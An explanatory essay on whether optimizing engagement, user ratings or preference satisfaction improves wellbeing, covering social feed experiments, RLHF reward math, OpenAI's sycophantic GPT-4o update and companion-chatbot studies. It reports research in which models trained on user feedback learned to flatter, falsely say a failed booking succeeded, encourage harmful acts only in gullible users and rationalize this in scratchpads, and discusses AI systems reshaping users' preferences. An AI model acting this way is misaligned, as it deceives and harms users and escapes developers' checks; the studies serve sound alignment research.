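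Stanford HAI overstates the study's findings in its summary, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), by reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the study, likes and reposts, which made up most of the engagement, were positively correlated with agreement.

After the study came out, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed that the algorithm had once favored replies. He said the company had recently given the reply predictor 15 times more weight for posts by friends, and that this had cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. This is an insider's account of his own product, not an independent test. If it is accurate, it supports Epstein and colleagues' explanation better than their own data do, because X actually changed the weights.

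A feed can also clash with someone's values without making her life worse. A woman who cares deeply about nature may open X to argue about basketball and pursue her interest in nature elsewhere. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* that when people could weight values themselves, their feeds differed substantially from engagement-driven ones. But this result also reflects what people chose and doesn't show whether they were better off.

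### Facebook's change of metric

In January 2018, Facebook tried to bring the goal of its news feed closer to users' wellbeing. Mark Zuckerberg announced that the teams behind the feed would aim to help people have more "meaningful social interactions" rather than find relevant content. He cited research suggesting that connecting with people we care about can be good for wellbeing, while passively reading or watching may not be. He also said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

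In 2021, Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported in the *Wall Street Journal* on internal Facebook documents. They described a formula for scoring posts in which a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a "significant" comment 30. A post that drew four significant comments in an argument would therefore earn 120 points, while a photo of a new baby that drew 100 likes would earn 100.

Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it now did better on the platform. Zuckerberg's argument had been about conversations between people who care about each other, but the score also rose when strangers insulted each other. A correlation between comments and wellbeing among friends was no reason to expect that more comments of every kind would make people better off.

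How much harm the change did is uncertain, because Hagey and Horwitz relied on documents rather than an experiment comparing users with and without the new metric. A Facebook spokesman told them that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which is true, but the change could still have made those divisions worse. The documents also suggest that the company had a less generous motive, which was to reverse a decline in commenting and posting.

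### Experiments that measured wellbeing

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, come closest to testing whether engagement-based ranking itself affects wellbeing. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned X users in the United States to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks; 4,965 of them completed the final survey.

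Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Their index of low wellbeing rose by 0.03, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The true effect could plausibly range from an improvement of about 0.04 to a worsening of about 0.10. Among people who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed, the index of low wellbeing changed by only 0.01. Switching to the algorithm therefore increased engagement with no detectable benefit or harm to users' wellbeing.

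The experiment was sensitive enough to detect other modest changes. People who switched to the algorithm became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative in their views on policy and current events. They also began to follow more conservative accounts. After the switch, even their chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts by such accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. This complicates the audits by Milli and Epstein, which treated the accounts people follow as their own choice, because the algorithm had probably already influenced some of those choices.

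Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day and raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. Yet the median participant wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks. By revealed preference, Facebook was worth about $100 to that person, even though people's reports of how they felt suggest that most of them might have been slightly better off without it.

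The two findings needn't contradict each other. People may have misjudged how they would feel without Facebook, or stayed on it out of habit. They may also have wanted it for reasons other than feeling good. Those who deactivated knew less about the news, and some people care more about being informed than about feeling good. A hedonist would say that those who left were better off, while a preference theorist would first ask whether they were glad to have left after trying life without it.

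Two much larger experiments before the 2020 election found smaller effects. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, compared people who left a platform for six weeks with people who left for only the first of those weeks. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. In a normal distribution, a gain of 0.060 moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Allcott and colleagues describe the improvement as marginal.

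These figures may understate the harm to some people. An average gain of 0.06 could come from one user in ten improving by 0.6 while nobody else changed. In exploratory analyses, people over 35 accounted for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram effect. The comparison group had also taken a week off, and may still have felt some benefit from it. Someone who leaves alone may also miss invitations if her friends still arrange parties on Facebook, though she might be better off if they all left together.

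But the weeks before a presidential election are an unusually unpleasant time to be on social media, so the benefit of leaving could be smaller in an ordinary month. On balance, these experiments give little support to the idea that Facebook or Instagram makes the typical adult miserable. They are even harder to reconcile with the idea that the hours people spend there improve their mood, because leaving should then have made their mood worse on average.

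### Habit and self-control

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tried to estimate how much social media use people would rather avoid. They paid some smartphone users to cut down on social media for a while and let others set limits on their own future screen time. Those who were paid continued to use social media less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is habit-forming. Those who could set limits did so and cut their screen time substantially, although they could have used their phones less without the limits. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use.

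That large share doesn't by itself show that people are worse off overall. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, about the same share of use is unwanted when a user wants 2 items and sees 2.9. If each item she wants is worth 3 to her and the time spent on any item is worth 1, she gains 4 from the items she wanted and loses 0.9 on the others, so she is still much better off with the app. If each item she wants is worth only 1.2, she gains 0.4 and loses 0.9, so she would be better off without it.

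The user in the model would foresee this and stay away, but real people may not, since Allcott, Gentzkow and Song also found that their participants were partly unaware of their self-control problems and paid too little attention to how habits form. A feed could therefore leave someone worse off than having no feed, even if she freely chooses to open it every day.

### Which substitutions have researchers tested?

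In the chain from wellbeing to predicted clicks, the audits test the steps where engagement stands in for what people want. But they compare engagement with what people say they want or value, not with what they would want if suitably informed. A reader who rejects a political opponent's post might welcome it if she knew what else the opponent had to say.

Much less is known about whether satisfying preferences improves wellbeing. The 2018 Facebook experiment is relevant because it measured both how much people asked to be paid to leave and how they felt afterwards. Outsiders can rarely check how accurately a company predicts clicks, because they would need its predictions and logs.

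Gauthier and colleagues' experiment directly measures how engagement-based ranking affects wellbeing. But it tested only the algorithm X used in 2023, and only for seven weeks. The app that competed with sleep looked beneficial in its early trial, and the null result for X's algorithm might not hold for a stronger algorithm, or for the same one after five years. A better experiment would randomly assign users of the same platform to feeds trained on different objectives and follow their wellbeing for at least a year. Only the platforms could easily run such an experiment at scale.

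## Does user approval show that a chatbot helps?

A chatbot's developer can ask users to rate each reply instead of guessing from how long they stay. These ratings are good evidence when users can check the reply themselves. Someone who asks why her spreadsheet formula fails, tries the suggested fix and then presses the thumbs-up button probably got the help she needed. But people also ask chatbots whether to leave a partner or change careers, and they usually rate those replies long before they know how things turned out.

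### How human ratings train a chatbot

Developers begin with a model that has learned to continue text and can produce many answers to the same question. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback to make the model more likely to give answers that people like. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) divides this process into two steps.

In the first, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$. In the usual formula, the scores predict the choices as follows:

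$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If 73 percent of raters prefer answer A, the reward model should score it 1 point above answer B. The gap is the same whether they prefer A because it is correct or because it is friendlier.

In the second step, training adjusts the chatbot to earn high scores, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$. The new model $\pi$ maximizes

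$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution multiplies the old probability of each answer $z$ by a factor that grows with its score:

$$\pi(z) \propto \pi_0(z)\, e^{r(z)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose one answer scores 0.1 more than another. Training multiplies its probability relative to the other answer's by 2.7 if the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0.1, and by 148 if $\lambda$ is 0.02. Gans proves that if the score equals the true probability that an answer is acceptable, training never lowers average acceptability, however weak the penalty. Training can lower it when other things affect the score.

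### What a rater can and cannot see

Someone reading a single reply can judge its tone, its clarity, and whether it addresses the question. She can't tell whether its facts are right unless she knows the subject or looks them up. She also can't see how the advice will work out or what better answer the chatbot might have given.

Developers can collect ratings from paid raters or from users. A paid rater who reads about a stranger's quarrel has no personal reason to want the stranger to be right. The user knows far more about the quarrel, but she is also the one a reply may flatter. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds that a chatbot usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters, whereas a user's messages may reveal her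 own.

Paid raters can also be misled. Williams and colleagues cite a user study by Wen and others in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people checking their answers to factual and coding questions.

### How a rare, flattering answer can win

In an appendix, Gans gives an example in which training on ratings makes a chatbot worse. The chatbot has three possible answers to a prompt. Each has a true acceptability $q$, the probability that it is acceptable, and a value $s$ for some spurious feature that the ratings reward although it has nothing to do with quality. The reward model gives 60 percent of the weight to acceptability:

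$$r = 0.6\,q + 0.4\,s.$$

The numbers below are his, but the descriptions are invented. Suppose a man asks for an opinion on his business plan, and the spurious feature is flattery.

| Answer | Starting probability | Acceptability $q$ | Flattery $s$ | Reward $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and detailed | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Vague | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Calls him a genius | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

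The worst answer has the highest reward, but it is rare at first. Putting these numbers into the formula for the trained model shows what happens as the penalty weakens:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Honest | Vague | Genius | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
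| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Close to 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Acceptability rises at first, as training replaces vague answers with honest ones. Once the vague answers are gone, the reward can rise further only if flattering answers replace honest ones, so acceptability falls. It drops below its starting level when $\lambda$ falls below about 0.008. Gao and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in their experiments with reward models.

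The developer would have little warning. Before training, reward and acceptability correlate at 0.88, and the flattering answer appears in only one in fifty replies. The outcome also depends on a small difference in the weights. If acceptability had a weight of 0.62 instead of 0.6, the honest answer would have the highest reward, and even the strongest optimization would end at an acceptability of 0.9.

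Gans chose these numbers to produce a failure, so they don't show how often failures happen. They also don't show that developers should avoid human ratings, since with a moderate penalty the man gets much better answers than the untrained model would give him.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

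OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weights on these signals affect what the model learns. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the problem because they sometimes favor agreeable replies. In Gans's example, lowering the weight on acceptability from 0.62 to 0.61 would make the flattering answer score highest.

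The company had checked the model in several ways before the launch:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard tests, including chat and personality | Generally good |
| A trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some testers felt that its behavior was slightly off |
| A pre-launch test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none |

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the testers who had doubts were more concerned about tone and style. The company launched the model despite their doubts because the numbers were favorable and users had reacted well. It later called this the wrong decision.

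The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would also do well in the trial. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies users prefer, and how much they use the product. The expert testers were useful because they were judging something other than user approval.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. User feedback therefore also helped to expose the problem. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's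 interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, someone may enjoy being told once that his idea is brilliant but grow suspicious if he is told the same about every idea.

The episode is good evidence that approval can mislead a developer, but weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment that removes only the thumbs signal. Neither includes an estimate of how many people the model harmed.

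### What models learned from simulated users

Williams and colleagues had already studied a model trained on user feedback alone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had been through safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, and these simulated users rated its replies good or bad. The researchers then trained the model to give more replies like the well-rated ones before starting the next round.

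They used four kinds of conversation:

| Situation | What tended to earn good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user feels tempted by something harmful, such as drugs | Encouragement | Encourage it and leave out the dangers |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | Say that the booking worked, or cast doubt on the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | The user trying it and enjoying it at first | Play down the risks |
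| A user asks a political question | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had behaved well in nearly all of these situations. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family learned similar behavior. The booking case is the clearest example of how a single rating can mislead. The user can't see that the tool failed, so she gives a thumbs-up and only later finds out that the trip wasn't booked.

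In these first experiments, every user rewarded the bad behavior. Williams and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic for the conversations about temptation, since many people who ask for help with a drug problem would rate honest advice more highly. They therefore repeated that case with a mixed population in which most users rewarded good advice and only a few, whom they call "gameable", rewarded encouragement to give in.

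Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them and encouraged only those users to do harmful things, while giving everyone else sound advice. Treating the two groups differently earns the highest score under this objective, because encouraging everybody loses points with the 98 percent and encouraging nobody loses points with the 2 percent.

As in the traffic simulation, a good average can hide serious harm to a few people, and here even those people may give the chatbot a thumbs-up. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the problem either. In the 2 percent case, the trained model scored no differently on them from the original model, presumably because the test questions didn't resemble messages from gameable users.

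Williams and colleagues also had some of their models write out their reasoning in a private scratchpad before replying. This reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, so a developer couldn't rely on it to tell whether the advice was good for the user. It is also weak evidence of intention, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply.

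The experiments used only simulated users, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them gameable. The background information about those users also described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, although the result held when the researchers removed this hint. The experiments show what training on approval can do if such people exist and something in their messages identifies them. Nobody knows how many there are, but OpenAI said in 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even one user in a thousand would be half a million people.

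### Advice that people liked

The main source of evidence about real people is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Science*, 2026). They first measured how often 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49 percent more often than people did.

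This figure comes mainly from questions asking for personal advice. Reddit users and advice columnists endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percent higher on average. The researchers counted only replies that clearly took a side, which left a median of 885 per model out of 3,027 questions. They report that other ways of counting gave the same pattern.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate of siding with the poster was zero by design. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases. A model answering at random would have done so half the time, so some of the 51 percent may reflect poor judgment about quarrels rather than a tendency to please users. The models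 also endorsed 47 percent of a set of statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how sycophantic replies affect the reader. In the first two, participants imagined being a person whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict. They read a reply that either took their side or said they were at fault. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

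| Effect of the sycophantic reply | First experiment (804 people) | Second experiment (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far people felt in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Repairing the relationship meant actions such as apologizing or changing one's own behavior. The first experiment varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. Neither variation significantly affected these two outcomes.

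People nevertheless preferred the sycophantic replies. In both the first and third experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model 6 to 9 percent more, and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions, according to a preprint of the same paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Participants called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one, so many evidently didn't notice that it was taking their side regardless. A company that chose between the two models by user ratings, or by how many people meant to return, would choose the sycophantic one.

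The researchers assigned the replies at random, so these differences are causal. But they compared flattering replies with critical ones, not with ordinary good advice. In the third experiment, Cheng and colleagues told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The gap could come from the flattery, the condemnation or both. People would be expected to prefer praise to condemnation, so a more useful comparison for developers would be with a tactful chatbot that asked how the other person saw the quarrel, which people might have liked just as much as the flattering one.

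The experiments also measured participants' intentions right after the conversation, not their later apologies or wellbeing. In the first two experiments, Reddit users' verdict gives some reason to think an apology was due. The third had no such verdict, and it used real conflicts that the researchers chose because they were ambiguous. Someone who stops apologizing to a bullying brother, for example, may be better off. The experiments therefore show most clearly that people who wanted an outside opinion liked and trusted a reply that told them little about whether they were right.

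### Chatbot use and wellbeing over time

To find out whether chatbots improve people's lives, researchers have to follow users for longer than one conversation. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reports the most favorable results, from several studies of companion apps, which are chatbots that act as a friend or partner. In one study, talking to a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than activities such as watching YouTube. In another, people felt less lonely after each use over a week. The chatbot's performance and whether it made people feel heard both helped explain the benefit. People also underestimated how much the companion would help.

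Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a longer experiment, published in 2025 as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one type of conversation (personal, non-personal or a free choice of topic).

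Voice at first seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and emotional dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than conversations on topics they chose freely, but somewhat less dependent on the chatbot. People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people, and this finding attracted the most attention.

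That last finding is only a correlation, because participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse for people than not using it.

A study of 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service where people create and talk to chatbot characters, raises the same problem. It appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, and Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes the results. Heavy use initially appeared to go with higher wellbeing, but this depended on who the users were and what they wanted. Heavy users who felt proud of their use or found it meaningful did well. Among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, heavy use went with lower wellbeing, most strongly among those seeking companionship.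 People who were more willing to share sensitive personal information also tended to be worse off, although confiding in other people usually goes with higher wellbeing.

The study also shows that people's descriptions of their own use can be unreliable. Just under 12 percent named companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, but slightly over half described the chatbots with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". In the 244 complete chat histories that users donated, they sought emotional or social support in more than 80 percent of the sessions. People willing to donate their chats may not be typical, but a survey that only asked users for their main reason would have missed most of the companionship use.

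Stanford HAI sometimes describes the results as if the chatbots had made people lonelier. A correlation can't establish that, since lonely people have more reason to use a companion chatbot. Suppose a chatbot raises a lonely man's wellbeing from 3 to 4, while his sociable neighbor, who never uses one, is at 7. Chatbot use is then correlated with lower wellbeing, even though it helped the only person who tried it.

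Studies that follow the same people over time can partly separate the two directions of causation. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a study that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. The results suggest that loneliness may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, and that this use may then make them lonelier. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) proposes a mechanism based on surveys of Character.AI users at two points in time, in which sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower wellbeing through less contact with people. Neither design rules out a third cause, such as a divorce that leads someone to use a chatbot and also leaves them lonelier a year later.

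*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used Reddit posts to compare people who used companion chatbots with similar people who did not. After they started using chatbots, users expressed more emotion and grief and wrote more about other people, but they also wrote more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. The increase in writing about loneliness doesn't necessarily mean that users became lonelier, because people who have just found somewhere to talk about their feelings might write about them more. Interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with chatbots, reported in *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), suggest that the same system can intensify whatever emotional state a person is already in, for better or worse, but so few interviews can't show how common each outcome is.

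The favorable and unfavorable findings may both be right, because they cover different lengths of time. In one made-up case of the loneliness simulator, comforting chats left the user better off for a month and worse off after that, so a one-week study would have found only benefits. The four-week trial would have ended just before the user became worse off. The 12-month study is long enough to detect such a pattern but can't show what caused it.

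## Would maximizing preference satisfaction, happiness or a list of goods avoid the problem?

Suppose researchers could follow the users of a companion chatbot for ten years without measurement error. They would know how happy each user was every day, which of her preferences were satisfied, how many friends she had, and how all of this would have differed without the chatbot. They could still disagree about whether the chatbot had benefited her, because they might disagree about what makes a life go well.

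Even with perfect measurement, developers would therefore still have to choose among the three accounts of wellbeing. There is a reasonable case for making each one an AI system's objective, but each causes a different problem when a capable system maximizes it.

### The case for preferences

The best-known proposal to make AI serve people's preferences comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sets out three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and human behavior is its ultimate source of information about them.

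The proposal differs because the machine is uncertain of its true objective, which Russell argues will make it defer more to people. Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to cancel a user's gym membership. It estimates a 60 percent chance that she would be pleased, which is worth 10, and a 40 percent chance that she would be upset, which is worth −20. Canceling without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Asking first and canceling only if she agrees has an expected value of 6, so the assistant asks. A system whose only goal is clicks has no such reason to ask.

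Another argument for maximizing preference satisfaction is that it respects autonomy. People usually know more about their own lives than an engineer does, and even when they are wrong, the decision is theirs. This argument supports leaving decisions to people more than it supports maximizing the satisfaction of their preferences. Hendrycks imagines a doctor who falsely tells a patient that he will probably die soon unless he loses weight. The patient loses the weight and becomes healthier. Many people would still object to the lie, which suggests that they value deciding for oneself as well as getting a good result.

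In the formal version of Russell's argument, called an assistance game, the machine learns a person's preferences while helping her. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, notes that the simplest assistance games don't address the possibility that the technology changes those preferences. An assistant that measured preferences perfectly would have no uncertainty left and no reason to ask about them, which could be harmful if they later changed.

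### Preferences that adapt

Adaptive preferences form when people stop wanting what they can't have without realizing that this is the reason. The philosopher Jon Elster explained them in *Sour Grapes* (1983) using Aesop's fable of a fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum used the idea to criticize preference-based measures of welfare. A woman who has never had enough food or any schooling may have learned to want very little, and may say that she is content. A government that counted only satisfied preferences would conclude that she needs no help. Measuring her preferences more accurately wouldn't change that conclusion, because she really does want very little.

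Preference theorists can reply that adapting is often sensible. A violinist who injures her hand and comes to love conducting is better off than one who spends thirty years wishing she could still play. Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from desires people deliberately shape. The reply is fair, but a theorist who accepts it has to consider where a preference came from as well as whether it is satisfied.

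The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that preferences are evidence of welfare but do not constitute it. Someone's preferences are good evidence of what benefits her if she is choosing for her own benefit, knows the relevant facts and judges them well. On this view, preference satisfaction is a proxy for welfare, even when measured perfectly. Similarly, holding a match under the bulb of a perfectly accurate thermometer raises its reading without warming the room.

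### Why changing people can be cheaper than serving them

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes how an AI system could do the equivalent. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. But its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It therefore supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied.

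Say that serving a user's present preferences yields $a$ points of satisfaction a day. Changing them costs $c$ points once, but the new preferences are easier to satisfy and yield $b$ points a day. Over $T$ days, the change pays off if

$$(b-a)\,T > c.$$

Whenever $b$ is larger than $a$, this holds for a long enough $T$. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person whose preferences can change from one set to another, where only the system can cause the change and nobody can reverse it. If the best long-run average satisfaction is higher after the change than before it, a system that maximizes satisfaction over a long enough period will cause the change.

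In their simplest example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one, he rates that step at −100, but he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each further one at +100. Over $H$ steps of conspiracy theories, his ratings add up to $100(H-2)$. If doing nothing is worth zero, the system therefore scores higher by converting him when it plans three or more steps ahead.

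The satisfaction score in this example takes Bob's judgment at each moment. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgment counts:

| Whose judgment counts | What the system does to Bob | Weakness of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Converts him if it plans three or more steps ahead | Often rewards changing people |
| Bob at the end | Converts him even in a single step | Ignores everything he thought earlier |
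| Bob at the start | Leaves him alone, or keeps him a believer if he began as one | Holds people to views they might outgrow |
| Bob as he would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Can't help him improve on that |
| Bob at each moment, but the system must not alter how his preferences develop | Leaves him alone | May forbid almost everything |
| Bob at the next step only | Leaves him alone | Ignores the future |
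| One version of Bob that someone has chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose |
| Every version of Bob, none of whom may lose | Nothing | Often forbids everything |

Planning only one step ahead protects Bob, but not people in general. A shortsighted recommender will show clickbait because the click comes immediately and the user's loss of trust comes later. A system that planned further ahead would avoid clickbait but might influence users in slower ways.

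Most readers will feel that Bob's original judgment should count, but the same numbers would describe a boy who hates his first piano lesson and loves the rest, and few people would want a tutor to leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics sometimes can't show which influence is legitimate. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes permissible preference change from manipulation, and suggests studying people's preferences about how their preferences change. Alice had such a preference when she asked the assistant to refuse her later requests. But a system that can change her taste in food may be able to change that preference too.

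### A simulated addiction

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose developers underestimate how much it changes the user. In each of 100 rounds, it recommends an item $x_t$, which is simply a number. The user's original taste is $\theta = 0.2$, but everything he consumes pulls his current taste toward it:

$$\theta_t = \frac{\alpha\theta + \sum_{j=1}^{t} x_j}{\alpha + t}.$$

The parameter $\alpha$ represents how firmly he holds on to his original taste. After each item, he says whether he would like a higher or lower number, and the recommender adjusts. The developers use a model of the user with $\alpha = 50$ to test 100,000 versions of the recommender that differ in how much they adjust. For the real user, $\alpha$ is 5. After 100 rounds, his original taste has a weight of one third in the developers' model but less than 5 percent in reality.

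The test score and the real score had a correlation of 0.8 across all versions. The version with the best test score, 61,099, had a real score of only 986, while the best real score was 56,539. Working through the first rounds by hand suggests why. The user answers according to his current taste, which the early recommendations have already shifted. The recommender settles about 0.04 away from his original taste, and his answers no longer move it back toward that taste.

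The results depend on whether the score compares items with the user's current taste or his original one. The paper's formula uses the current taste, giving each item a score of $1/(0.00001 + \text{distance}^2)$, but its reported results fit a comparison with the original taste, which is also how El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe satisfaction in words. If the score used the current taste, the recommender could raise it without learning anything about the user. For example, if it recommended 0 in every round, the real user's satisfaction would rise from 36 in the first round to about 9,900 in the last, because his taste moves toward the item. Measured against his original taste, his satisfaction would stay at 25 throughout.

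El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the simulation suggestive rather than compelling evidence, which is reasonable because they chose both values of $\alpha$. The simulation does show that a test can accurately measure what a user wants today and still miss the harm, because the developers were wrong only about how easily the user's taste would change.

### Do idealized preferences escape this?

Idealized preferences, meaning what people would want if suitably informed, seem to avoid the problem. Soothing Alice's worries changes what she actually wants but not what she would want if she understood everything relevant, so it doesn't raise the score.

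But serving the right preferences can still change a person for the worse. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would come to dislike the life, and in their model he rates every further step of it at −10. If his original ambition would survive any amount of information, an assistant that serves it will make him a poet and keep him one, even though he no longer wants to be.

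Hendrycks describes a man who loves country music but whose idealized preference is for opera. If he has a miserable time at the opera, it is hard to believe that going was good for him. One reply, following a proposal by the philosopher Peter Railton, is to ask what an informed version of the man would want for him as he is. The informed version might love opera but want him to go to a country concert. This handles the opera case well, but it doesn't settle when to idealize a person's preferences. Information may lead a person to different conclusions depending on what she already cares about, so if a chatbot changes what a user cares about over a year, her idealized preferences may differ from those she had at the start.

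In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept idealization for changes that come from learning or reflection. A man who stops wanting to eat a mushroom when he learns that it is poisonous has become better informed. But preferences also change when people drift, adapt to their circumstances or deliberately take up a new way of life. These changes don't make people better informed, so idealization can't determine which preferences should count.

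Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences as the target with standards that suit an AI system's social role. A general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which society would have to agree on. A good assistant admits that it is unsure what the user wants, and helps her make a hard choice without pretending to know the answer. It lets her values grow without manipulating them, and it refuses to harm others for her. They argue that current training already works partly this way, because raters often judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally like it.

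The proposal is attractive because it doesn't require the system to maximize anyone's welfare. A human assistant can be good at her job without a theory of wellbeing. But developers would still have to score whether a chatbot meets the standard, and a chatbot can learn to sound respectful of a user's choices while steering those choices. The standard also depends on what counts as manipulation, and people disagree about that.

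### Happiness as the objective

A system that maximizes happiness has no reason to satisfy a preference that makes someone miserable. *Happiness*, a companion page to Hendrycks's textbook, points out that people often choose badly for themselves, such as by putting off important work or drinking to escape their problems. An assistant that served only their revealed preferences would help them do these things. Hedonism also allows for differences in taste, since it doesn't require everyone to enjoy the same things.

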